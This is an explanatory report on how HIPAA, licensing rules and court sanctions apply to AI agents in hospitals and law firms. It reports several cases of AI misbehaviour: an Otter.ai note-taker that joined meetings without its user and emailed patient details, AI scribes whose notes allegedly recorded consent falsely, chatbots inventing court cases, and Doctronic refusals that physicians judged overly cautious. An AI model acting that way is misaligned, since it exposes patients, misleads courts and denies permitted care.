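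If information reaches someone who shouldn't have it, HIPAA treats this as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who received it, whether they saw it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. If the agent sends the scan appointment to the wrong cardiology clinic, and the clinic confirms that it deleted the message unread, the hospital may not have to notify anyone. It will usually have to give notice if the message went to the man's employer.

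The hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify HHS within that time; it can report smaller breaches after the end of the year. A vendor has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, so many hospitals negotiate a much shorter limit. An agent can quickly expose more than 500 patients through one mistake, such as using the wrong column of a contact list when texting everyone on it, whereas a receptionist who misreads a phone number exposes only one.

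### What federal officials have said about AI

The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA within HHS, has not issued separate binding rules for AI agents. Morgan Lewis reported that in an April 2026 speech its director, Paula Stannard, wanted organisations to apply the Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. Her office had identified risks including leaks, deliberately corrupted data, and exposure of patient information where no business associate contract exists. She also said that the office would extend its enforcement drive, which targets organisations with missing risk analyses, to those that identify risks but have no detailed plan to manage them. The speech creates no legal duties, but it is a good guide to what investigators will ask for first.

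HHS proposed stricter security rules in December 2024, but they are not final. They would be the first update to the Security Rule since 2013, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. The current rule labels some measures, including encryption, as "addressable", meaning an organisation may use a reasonable alternative if it documents why. The proposal would end that flexibility and require a full inventory of technology, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. A hospital would probably have to list each agent that accesses patient records.

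Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reported that the office received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposed overhaul. HHS has since moved the expected date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). These dates are projections, and Clark Hill thought HHS might be considering a narrower version. The delay matters less for agents than it may seem, because unique user identification, activity logs and risk analysis are already mandatory.

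HHS has finalised a different HIPAA rule that is easy to confuse with this proposal. The rule's changes to the Privacy Rule were published on 19 November 2026 and take effect on 19 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Organisations then have 180 days to comply, until about mid-July, and longer to revise some existing business associate contracts (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The 2021 proposal behind these changes included a new exception to the minimum necessary limit for care coordination and case management (Fenwick, *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*). A hospital should read the final wording before relying on that exception to widen an agent's access.

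Vendors' claims have the least authority. HHS does not certify software as "HIPAA compliant", so that phrase on a website is marketing. At most, it means the vendor will sign a business associate contract and that a careful customer could use the product lawfully.

### What one provider's terms leave to the customer

OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) is part of the company's business associate contract, so its customers have to follow it. The March 2026 version covers OpenAI's developer interface and some organisational versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT for Healthcare has a separate guide.

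Many of the features that customers may not use with patient information make ChatGPT more like an agent. They include agent mode, memories, the coding agent Codex and the web browser Atlas, none of which OpenAI had evaluated for HIPAA compliance. Customers also may not use web search with patient information, because it can send text to outside search companies. OpenAI recommends turning off connections to other apps for a similar reason. The customer controls these settings and is "solely liable" for any HIPAA breach that results from failing to disable these features. A hospital that has signed the right contract could therefore still break it by leaving agent mode on.

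The customer is also responsible for managing access, securing staff devices, monitoring how people use the service and backing up patient information. The Security Rule already assigns much the same tasks to the hospital, and they remain its responsibility under the contract with OpenAI.

Different terms apply when a vendor builds its own agent through the developer interface. The vendor must arrange for OpenAI to limit what OpenAI logs or stores, and must activate this separately for each account. An engineer who opens a second account to test an update on real charts could send them to OpenAI outside the agreed terms. The engineer is also not allowed to attach a screenshot of a patient's faulty renewal when asking OpenAI for technical help. A vendor that serves several hospitals needs permission from each one and must delete a hospital's data if it loses that permission.

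OpenAI also bars customers from using its services to maintain the official records that providers use to make decisions about patients, so a renewal agent should write its results into the hospital's own system. OpenAI can suspend the arrangement if it reasonably suspects that a customer has broken its terms, and the customer must then stop sending patient information. A clinic that relies on the agent for 80 renewals a day needs another way to handle them if this happens.

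### A note-taker that attended without its user

An incident at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, involved an AI tool that the hospital had never approved. The hospital's liver specialists met online to discuss patients. One of them left in 2023, but closing his hospital account did not remove him from the invitation list because he had used his personal email address. In September 2024, he installed Otter.ai, a program that records and transcribes meetings, and gave it access to his calendar. The AI agent then attended the meetings without him, according to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*.

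On 23 September, the tool joined the meeting, recorded it, and automatically emailed 65 people a summary with a link to the full transcript. The transcript covered seven inpatients. It included their names, diagnoses and treatment, according to a copy of the privacy commissioner's letter in the AI Incident Database. The hospital learned of the recording from that email. If the tool had emailed only the former physician, the hospital might not have noticed, and the tool could have joined the next meeting too.

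The hospital notified Ontario's privacy commissioner on 17 December, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *AI Scribes and Privacy Risks*. The commissioner published a response under the province's health privacy law on 27 October 2025, according to DWW's *An Otter Disaster*. HIPAA did not apply, but the same events at an American hospital would probably have been a breach under it. If that hospital had discovered the recording on the day of the meeting, it would have had to notify the seven patients by 22 November.

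Ordinary access control would have prevented this. The hospital could have removed former staff from recurring invitations, and the host could have admitted each participant from a virtual waiting room and kept out any unfamiliar program. Better contracts would not have helped, because the hospital had no relationship with Otter.ai and did not know that anyone was using it.

### Lawsuits over recorded visits

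In the United States, patients have sued several health systems for using AI to record their visits. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so they rely on other laws. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording.

In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that a clinic had recorded his July appointment without his consent using Abridge, an AI tool that drafts visit notes. He says he found out by reading his visit notes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). Patients in this case and in *Stewart v. Kurien* also claim that the AI's notes falsely recorded that they had been told about the recording and had agreed to it (Holland & Knight, 2026).

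On 8 April 2026, patients filed a proposed class action against two more California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over their use of Abridge, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. The patients allege that they had no clear notice that an AI platform would record their conversations and send them outside the clinic. The Sharp case was still open when they filed this suit, and Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking permission, as EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* noted.

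A valid business associate contract with Abridge would not defeat these claims. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient information for treatment without consent, but it does not override stricter state privacy laws. California's recording law allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, so a clinic that unlawfully recorded 2,000 visits could owe $10 million.

If the claims about false consent are true, those notes are worse than no record of consent. A sentence that software adds to a note is weak evidence that the patient consented, and a patient who remembers otherwise can use it to dispute the rest of the chart. A clinic would have better evidence if recording could not start until the patient agreed on a screen that saved the time of the agreement.

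### Where HIPAA stops

Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information and for whom, so the same blood test result can be protected in one setting and not in another. If a patient asks about her result through an assistant on her hospital's website, HIPAA applies to the hospital and its vendor. If she downloads the result and uploads it to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally does not apply, because the chatbot company isn't working for her hospital. If her physician pastes the result into his personal chatbot account, HIPAA applies to him, and he has probably violated it. OpenAI, for example, excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT from its business associate contract.

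Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. The agency's Health Breach Notification Rule requires some health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures, although it is less clear when the rule covers a general chatbot. Washington State's consumer health data law lets people sue. None of these laws gives patients everywhere the same protection their records had at the hospital.

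More records will probably cross this boundary under the new Privacy Rule. It cuts the time providers have to answer a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, with one possible 30-day extension. It also provides for free electronic transfers to a "personal health application" of the patient's choice, which Pennic describes as a consumer-directed app that no HIPAA-covered organisation or business associate manages. Under earlier HHS guidance, a hospital can't refuse such a transfer just because it doubts how the app will use the data. The hospital may still warn the patient first, which would help many patients because people often assume that the law protects medical records wherever they go.

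## Can an agent act without a professional approving each task?

Regulators generally expect a licensed person to approve an agent's important work before it takes effect, but two have begun to allow other arrangements. Utah has an agreement with the company Doctronic under which AI may eventually renew prescriptions before a physician reviews them. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has authorised Garfield, a law firm whose AI recovers unpaid debts and asks the client to approve each step.

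Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, sort clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. At the third level, a person must authorise each case before the software acts. At the fourth, the software acts within set bounds without that permission. They classify each task separately, so one product could renew a cholesterol drug on its own but need a physician's authorisation to renew a blood thinner. They consider the higher levels optional, and a product's level does not show that it is safe.

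### Why the law expects a human licence holder

Every American state bars people from practising law or medicine without a licence, and breaking this rule is often a crime. Applicants must complete training, pass exams and satisfy the licensing body that they are of good character. Software can pass the exams, but much of the rest of the licensing system only makes sense for a person. For example, the threat of suspension works because professionals need their income and reputation.

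If an agent practises law or medicine without a licensed professional responsible for its work, enforcement would probably target the company that offers it. A professional who helps may also face discipline. Model Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers from assisting in the unauthorized practice of law, and a medical board can discipline a physician who lets an unlicensed service use her name.

Prescriptions also fall under federal drug law, which requires a prescriber licensed by law. A state can waive its own rules but not this requirement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah, so the pilot there depends partly on the FDA not changing its position.

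English law reserves some legal work, including the conduct of litigation, to authorised persons, which can be firms as well as individuals. The SRA could therefore authorise Garfield as a company without deciding whether software can be a solicitor.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to relax rules for supervised trials. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing. The office, the division and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) still described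 the tests as under way on 27 October 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

Under the agreement, the division will not enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's AI renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also will not discipline a clinician merely for being named as the prescriber, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Once physicians stop reviewing every renewal in advance, a prescription could carry the name of someone who has never seen it and whose licence is not at risk. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it.

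The agreement closes one route to accountability, professional discipline, but a patient harmed by a renewal can still sue Doctronic. However, the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting claims about renewals from the cap. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, as Tanner reported, but that does little for patients if the company's terms defeat their claims.

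### How a renewal works

A patient creates an account, proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If clinical guidelines support the renewal, the software can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and it allows only a limited number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

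The original list has about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled drugs and injections. The software must pass a case to a Utah-licensed physician if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI.

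The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and all escalated cases every quarter.

To end the first phase, Doctronic must reach 250 patients and show consistent safety, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be far weaker than the agreement requires. A physician who reads every decision the next day can phone any patient who should not have received the drug, but a 10% check would miss such patients in the other 90% of cases.

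### The first five months

Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so physicians were approving every renewal. The results so far therefore measure how often physicians agree with the software, not what happens when it acts alone.

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations, but this measure is generous because adding a reviewer can only raise it. Physicians thought 31% of the software's refusals were overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more.

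At the 91% rate, a first reviewer would want more information about roughly 90 of every 1,000 recommended renewals. In the third phase, physicians would see only five to nine of these. Most of the 90 may be harmless. After about three months, the AI office reported no serious safety incidents in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the software, but the office thought existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

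The sample is small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has begun an independent review. A larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI missed an abnormal blood test, the physicians could miss it too.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or the drug may have stopped working. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without being assessed may stay on outdated treatment for years.

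The state refused the next day. It pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. It invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals, and the AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board. The state's first argument is sound during phase one, but the board was objecting to a plan meant to end that review.

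The board's concern is most serious where the software lacks the patient's medical record. Lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium, is on Doctronic's list. If a hospital has recorded a dangerous potassium level, the dispensing records from Surescripts will not show it, and the patient may not know. The AI office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but physicians usually check potassium and kidney function in patients who take lisinopril.

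In its memorandum, the office acknowledged that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. It also argued that ordinary practice often falls short of the ideal. Busy clinics approve renewals in batches, telehealth physicians often lack a patient's earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission.

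The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's outside record or, if it could not, to give the patient a free video appointment. It rejected this as too great a barrier to access and recommended that Doctronic only encourage these steps and record why patients decline. This choice is hard to justify on access grounds, because patients without a retrievable record could still have used the service after one free appointment. The rule would mainly have excluded people who refused or could not manage a video call.

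The office was stricter about some riskier drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and screening patients for signs of bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test that includes potassium, but the memorandum proposed no such test for lisinopril.

### Garfield and the client's approval

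Garfield is closer to an ordinary law firm. Philip Young, a litigation solicitor, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded it to help small businesses recover unpaid debts in the small claims court. In England and Wales, this court generally handles claims of up to £10,000. The system can take a client through the process as far as the trial. At launch, Garfield charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening a claim.

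When the SRA announced the authorisation in May 2025, it said it had sought reassurance about how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, to avoid invented cases, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, as at any other firm, and the firm must carry professional indemnity insurance. Young planned to check every output himself at first and only a sample later.

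The client's approval shows that the client wants to take the step, but it is a poor test of whether the step is legally correct. Suppose a plumber is owed £3,000 and approves a claim against the builder who hired him. If the contract was with the builder's company, the claim names the wrong defendant. The plumber is unlikely to notice, and a solicitor who reads only a sample of claims may never see this one.

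Such mistakes are easier to tolerate because the work is limited to small claims. Little money is at stake, a court can often allow a correction, and the loser rarely has to pay the other side's legal costs. By contrast, a patient who takes the wrong tablets for three months may suffer irreversible harm.

Garfield's performance is harder to judge. The SRA promised to monitor the new model closely, but it does not routinely publish performance data about individual firms, so outsiders can't compare Garfield's error rate with Doctronic's. Garfield's case also doesn't settle how far an agent may act alone. Almost a year after the authorisation, the Law Society found no evidence of agentic AI in legal practice, and Garfield arguably doesn't contradict that finding, because it waits for the client at each step.

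### What takes the place of approval

The two arrangements place responsibility differently.

| | Doctronic in Utah | Garfield in England |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A temporary promise not to enforce licensing law | Ordinary authorisation as a law firm |
| Limit on tasks | Renewals of listed drugs | Small debt claims, with no case law proposed by AI |
| Approval of each step | A physician in phase one; nobody before the drug is issued in later phases | The client |
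| Named professional | A prescriber protected from discipline for being named | Solicitors who remain accountable |
| Reporting | Monthly reports to the state, including complaints and agreement rates | Supervision by the SRA |
| Insurance | Malpractice cover | Compulsory indemnity cover |

Garfield's solicitors have more reason to keep checking than Doctronic's named prescriber, because their careers depend on the system working. Utah relies more on the company and the state. This may be fairer to a physician who could not realistically read every renewal, but nobody who could lose a licence has to take responsibility for each one.

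None of the substitutes fully replaces approval. Limiting the agent's tasks keeps it away from the most dangerous work. Insurance pays only after harm has occurred, and sampling can miss rare mistakes. If 1% of 1,000 renewals were unsafe and physicians read 50 of them, they would have about a 60% chance of seeing no unsafe ones.

Reporting can reveal patterns that a sample misses, but Doctronic has to report only the complaints it receives and the harm it learns of. A patient who collapses at home and goes to hospital may never tell the company. Utah could find more of these cases by comparing Doctronic's patient list with hospital admissions.

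### Whether AI should hold a licence

By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had joined Utah in passing laws that allow supervised trials of healthcare AI under relaxed rules, and seven more states were considering such laws, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported that Utah's pilots now include Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

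Some proposals would make the permission permanent. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the product, according to the Office of Representative David Schweikert's *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA-approved drugs*. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, would create a new type of licensed healthcare provider for AI, which would need a bond and insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* is a similar model bill for state legislators, and the Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* would set up a "board of autonomous medical practice" to oversee such providers.

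One argument for licensing is that device regulation no longer fits the technology. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, noted that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. A system that can discuss almost any symptom is hard to test in the same way. Bressman and colleagues thought that letting AI practise independently might still be a stretch. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that Bressman and another group of academics both thought licensing would require new federal capabilities. The other group wanted Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight.

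Device law and licensing law may both apply. Penn LDI argued in another article that Doctronic's service meets the definition of a medical device in FDA guidance. Utah and Doctronic answer that prescribing is part of medical practice, which the states regulate.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* describes this as a clear line between a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine. Physicians and the companies that want to move that line both have a financial interest in where it falls. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, nurses and physicians feared that the Cicero bill would weaken patient protections and hand clinicians' responsibilities to autonomous systems.

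The AMA's policy does not determine what happens in Utah, where Doctronic has no physician's licence and doesn't need one. The Federation of State Medical Boards has addressed such services more directly, by asking a working group to examine agents that may be practising medicine with little or no physician supervision, according to the New York State Education Department (2026). In July 2026, Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warned the federation that temporary oversight can quickly give way to autonomous decisions with less physician involvement.

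The federation's recommendations followed in December. They call for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, and for standards like those for physicians (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The recommendations have no force until state boards adopt them, and even then a board may lack the power to apply them. Utah's board, for example, only advises the state and could not stop a pilot that most of its members opposed.

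A licence for AI would at least make clear who has that power, and it could require insurance from the start. But a board might be reluctant to suspend a widely used system, because that could cut off all its patients on the same day, whereas suspending one physician leaves thousands of others at work. The board would also have to decide whether each software update needs a new licence.

### Does this improve access to care?

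Supporters of these services argue mainly that they expand access to care. Doctronic told Utah in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The AI office cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and research linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. The Cicero Institute adds that without a licence, AI services cannot bill insurers and must charge patients directly, which excludes those who can't pay.

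Renewals meet only part of a real need. Doctronic can help only people who already have a prescription, so it does nothing for someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure. The figure of 125,000 deaths covers every reason for missing medication, including cost, side effects and forgetting. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but he included being unable to afford the drug in that share, and faster renewals would not lower its price.

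Patients who don't use an AI to renew a prescription don't always face a long wait for an appointment. Doctronic's proposal mentioned more than 100 physicians in Utah who offered video visits for $39. For many patients, the benefit of an AI renewal is therefore the money and time it saves over a video visit, which still matters to someone who runs out of tablets on a Saturday night.

Evidence of benefit is limited. After three months, the AI office had only anecdotal praise for the service's round-the-clock availability and support for several languages. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but that could be because the service mostly attracts people who are comfortable online and already take their drugs reliably. A better test would be to offer the service to a random half of patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, then compare how many days each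 group goes without medication and how many patients in each group end up in hospital.

The argument that Garfield widens access to legal help is also plausible, since few solicitors will chase a £900 invoice for a fee that makes the claim worthwhile. The SRA argued that it could not turn away innovations with large public benefits while many small businesses struggle to find affordable help. But small claims that went to trial in 2025 took around a year to get there, and cheaper paperwork does not shorten that wait and may lengthen it if it brings in many more claims.

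## Whom have courts and bars punished for AI errors in legal work?

When AI has put false material into a court filing, judges have mostly punished the lawyers who signed or filed it, including some who didn't know that anyone had used AI. They have treated supervisors and law firms less consistently. Some clients have lost their cases. The leading decisions have not involved the companies that make the AI.

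### Mata v. Avianca and the duties involved

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it gave him at least six cases that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading them. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, Schwartz and LoDuca at first defended the citations and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of how they behaved after the other side challenged the citations.

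Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then briefly imported its text as if it were a real case (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

A false citation can breach several duties, which differ in what the lawyer has to know and who can be punished.

| Source of the duty | What breaches it | Must the lawyer know? | Who can answer for it |
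|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Presenting a document to a federal trial court without a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts | No | The lawyer who signs or presents it, others responsible, and usually the firm |
| Model Rule 3.3, on candour | Making a false statement to a court, or failing to correct an important one | Yes | The lawyer who made the statement |
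| Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, on supervision | Failing to make reasonable efforts to supervise | No, but responsibility for another person's particular act usually requires it | Partners, managers and direct supervisors |
| A court's inherent power over its own cases | Abusing the court's process | Bad faith, or conduct that amounts to it | Lawyers, firms and parties |

Lawyers have a duty to correct false citations, even those they made innocently. Once the other side points out that a cited case does not exist, the lawyer knows about the error, and leaving the citation in place can violate Rule 3.3.

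### Johnson v. Dunn: one error and seven verdicts

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama allocated blame most carefully in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow filed two routine motions about gathering evidence, which contained five false citations from ChatGPT. One gave the name of a real case that was actually about a criminal sentence, and another gave a case that did not exist. Johnson's lawyers noticed, and Judge Anna Manasco searched for the cases herself without success.

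She then considered each person separately.

| Who | Part in the motions | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to both drafts | None of the citations | Sanctioned |
| William Cranford, who drafted the motions | Signed and filed both, unaware of ChatGPT | Grammar and typing errors in Reeves's additions | Sanctioned |
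| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Let Cranford put his name on both, unaware of ChatGPT | Did not read the first; scanned the second but not its citations | Sanctioned |
| Daniel Chism, associate | Received drafts by email; his name was on one motion | Nothing, as he had no role in either motion | Released |
| Lynette Potter, lawyer at the firm | None; Cranford added her name to the other motion by mistake | Nothing, as she never saw it | Released |
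| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers in 2023 and required approval and full checks for research with such tools | Paid for a review of past filings | Released |
| Dunn, the client | None | Nothing, as he did not know | No sanction |

Manasco could not use Rule 11, because it excludes motions about the exchange of evidence. She thought this gap was probably unintended, since the rules that do govern such motions gave her no way to punish false statements of law. She also doubted that Alabama's version of Rule 3.3 applied, because it covers only knowing falsehoods and none of the three lawyers knew that the citations were false. That left her inherent power, which required her to find bad faith or something equivalent, because simple recklessness is not enough in that part of the country.

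Manasco found that all three had gone beyond it. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from courts and from his own firm. Cranford could have discovered the problem with a single spot check, and she thought his conduct would have been a "textbook" Rule 11 violation in any other kind of motion. Lunsford had not checked the citations or asked anyone else to, and he told her his team normally worked this way. A few hours after she demanded an explanation, he also asked to be excused from the hearing.

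Judge Manasco reprimanded the three lawyers publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She chose not to fine them. Earlier fines had mostly been between $500 and $5,000, and she thought the number of new cases showed that such fines did not deter anyone.

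EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* criticised the order and called for a more calibrated approach to sanctions. The criticism is strongest for Cranford, because many lawyers would trust a citation that a senior partner had just added, and another judge might have found only negligence. The finding against Lunsford is easier to defend because it concerned a habit rather than a single lapse. It was also, in effect, about supervision, although Manasco based it on her inherent power, not Rule 5.1.

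### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky: the lawyer, the local lawyer and the client

The Couvrette case led to the largest financial penalty among the American entries in Charlotin's database as of October 2026, according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), an account by the legal data company Vaquill. Joanne Couvrette was suing two of her brothers over the family winery. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, represented her side for free. He needed a local lawyer to appear in Oregon's federal court, and Timothy Murphy agreed to take that role.

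Between January and May 2025, Brigandi filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained fabricated quotations. The brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two invented cases on 4 April and suggested that AI might have produced them. Four weeks later, Brigandi filed a brief with six more. He eventually submitted amended versions that removed the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases were supposed to support. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

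In December 2025, Clarke found that Brigandi had violated Rule 11 and a local rule that incorporates Oregon's conduct rules, including Rule 3.3. He fined Brigandi $15,500, using amounts set by the Oregon Court of Appeals of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations. Clarke worried that a lawyer could treat a predictable fine as a cost of doing business, so he also made Brigandi pay 85% of the $94,704 in legal fees that the brothers had spent because of the briefs. This brought Brigandi's total to about $96,000.

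Murphy had not written or signed the briefs. He told the court that he glanced at the first one three days after Brigandi filed it, did not review the others, and learned of the invented cases only when the brothers' lawyers emailed him in May. Clarke nevertheless ordered him in March 2026 to pay the other 15% of the fees, about $14,200. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) reproduces much of the order. A local rule required Murphy, as the Oregon lawyer, to "meaningfully participate" in the case. Clarke accepted that this does not normally mean checking the other lawyer's citations. But the court had already warned both sides about Brigandi's mistakes, and Murphy chose not to check Brigandi's work despite having serious doubts about him.

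The client lost more than either lawyer. The brothers argued that Couvrette had often represented herself in court and had probably used AI to write the briefs. LexBlog reported that Clarke found the evidence "persuasive", and that Murphy also came to suspect that Brigandi had put his own name on Couvrette's work. Neither Couvrette nor Brigandi explained what had happened. Under Rule 11, a judge cannot fine a client for her lawyer's unsupported legal arguments but can impose other sanctions. Clarke permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Couvrette had been seeking $12 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

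Some of this is still in dispute. By June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the $15,500, and in July he told the court that he had never used AI. Couvrette's side has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but its notice of appeal names later rulings about a counterclaim.

Brigandi was responsible for the briefs because he had presented them to the court, whether he, his client or a chatbot had written them. Clarke therefore did not need to establish who had typed the prompts.

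### The main sanctions of 2026

In June, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, for six months in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) over briefs with nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and serious distortions of real decisions. Brief writers without law licences had prepared the work, and the lawyers admitted that they had not checked its citations. The court called this admission an "extraordinary confession", according to *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026). Sethi and Rounds had first blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was involved, but later accepted that the writers had "probably" used it without permission.

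The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It attributed the severity of the sanctions mainly to the lawyers' false statements, which had continued through oral argument and into other cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The writers were nonlawyers covered by Rule 5.3, but the court could hold the lawyers responsible without deciding how well they had supervised anyone. Lawyers violate the rules when they sign and file a document that cites an invented case, so it generally doesn't matter whether software or a person invented it.

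Other judges have been equally unimpressed by lawyers who blame their staff. Hoodline (2026) reported that Bill Ghiorso, an Oregon lawyer, said he had one day to prepare a brief and had trusted a paralegal's research. The brief contained at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations. Under the Oregon Court of Appeals' schedule of penalties, he owed at least $16,500, but the court reduced this to $10,000 because he had explained the errors in detail, introduced new office procedures, and responded before the court published the schedule. In April, the Sixth Circuit considered it inadequate for a lawyer to rely on "staff" to supervise AI's work when no lawyer supervised it.

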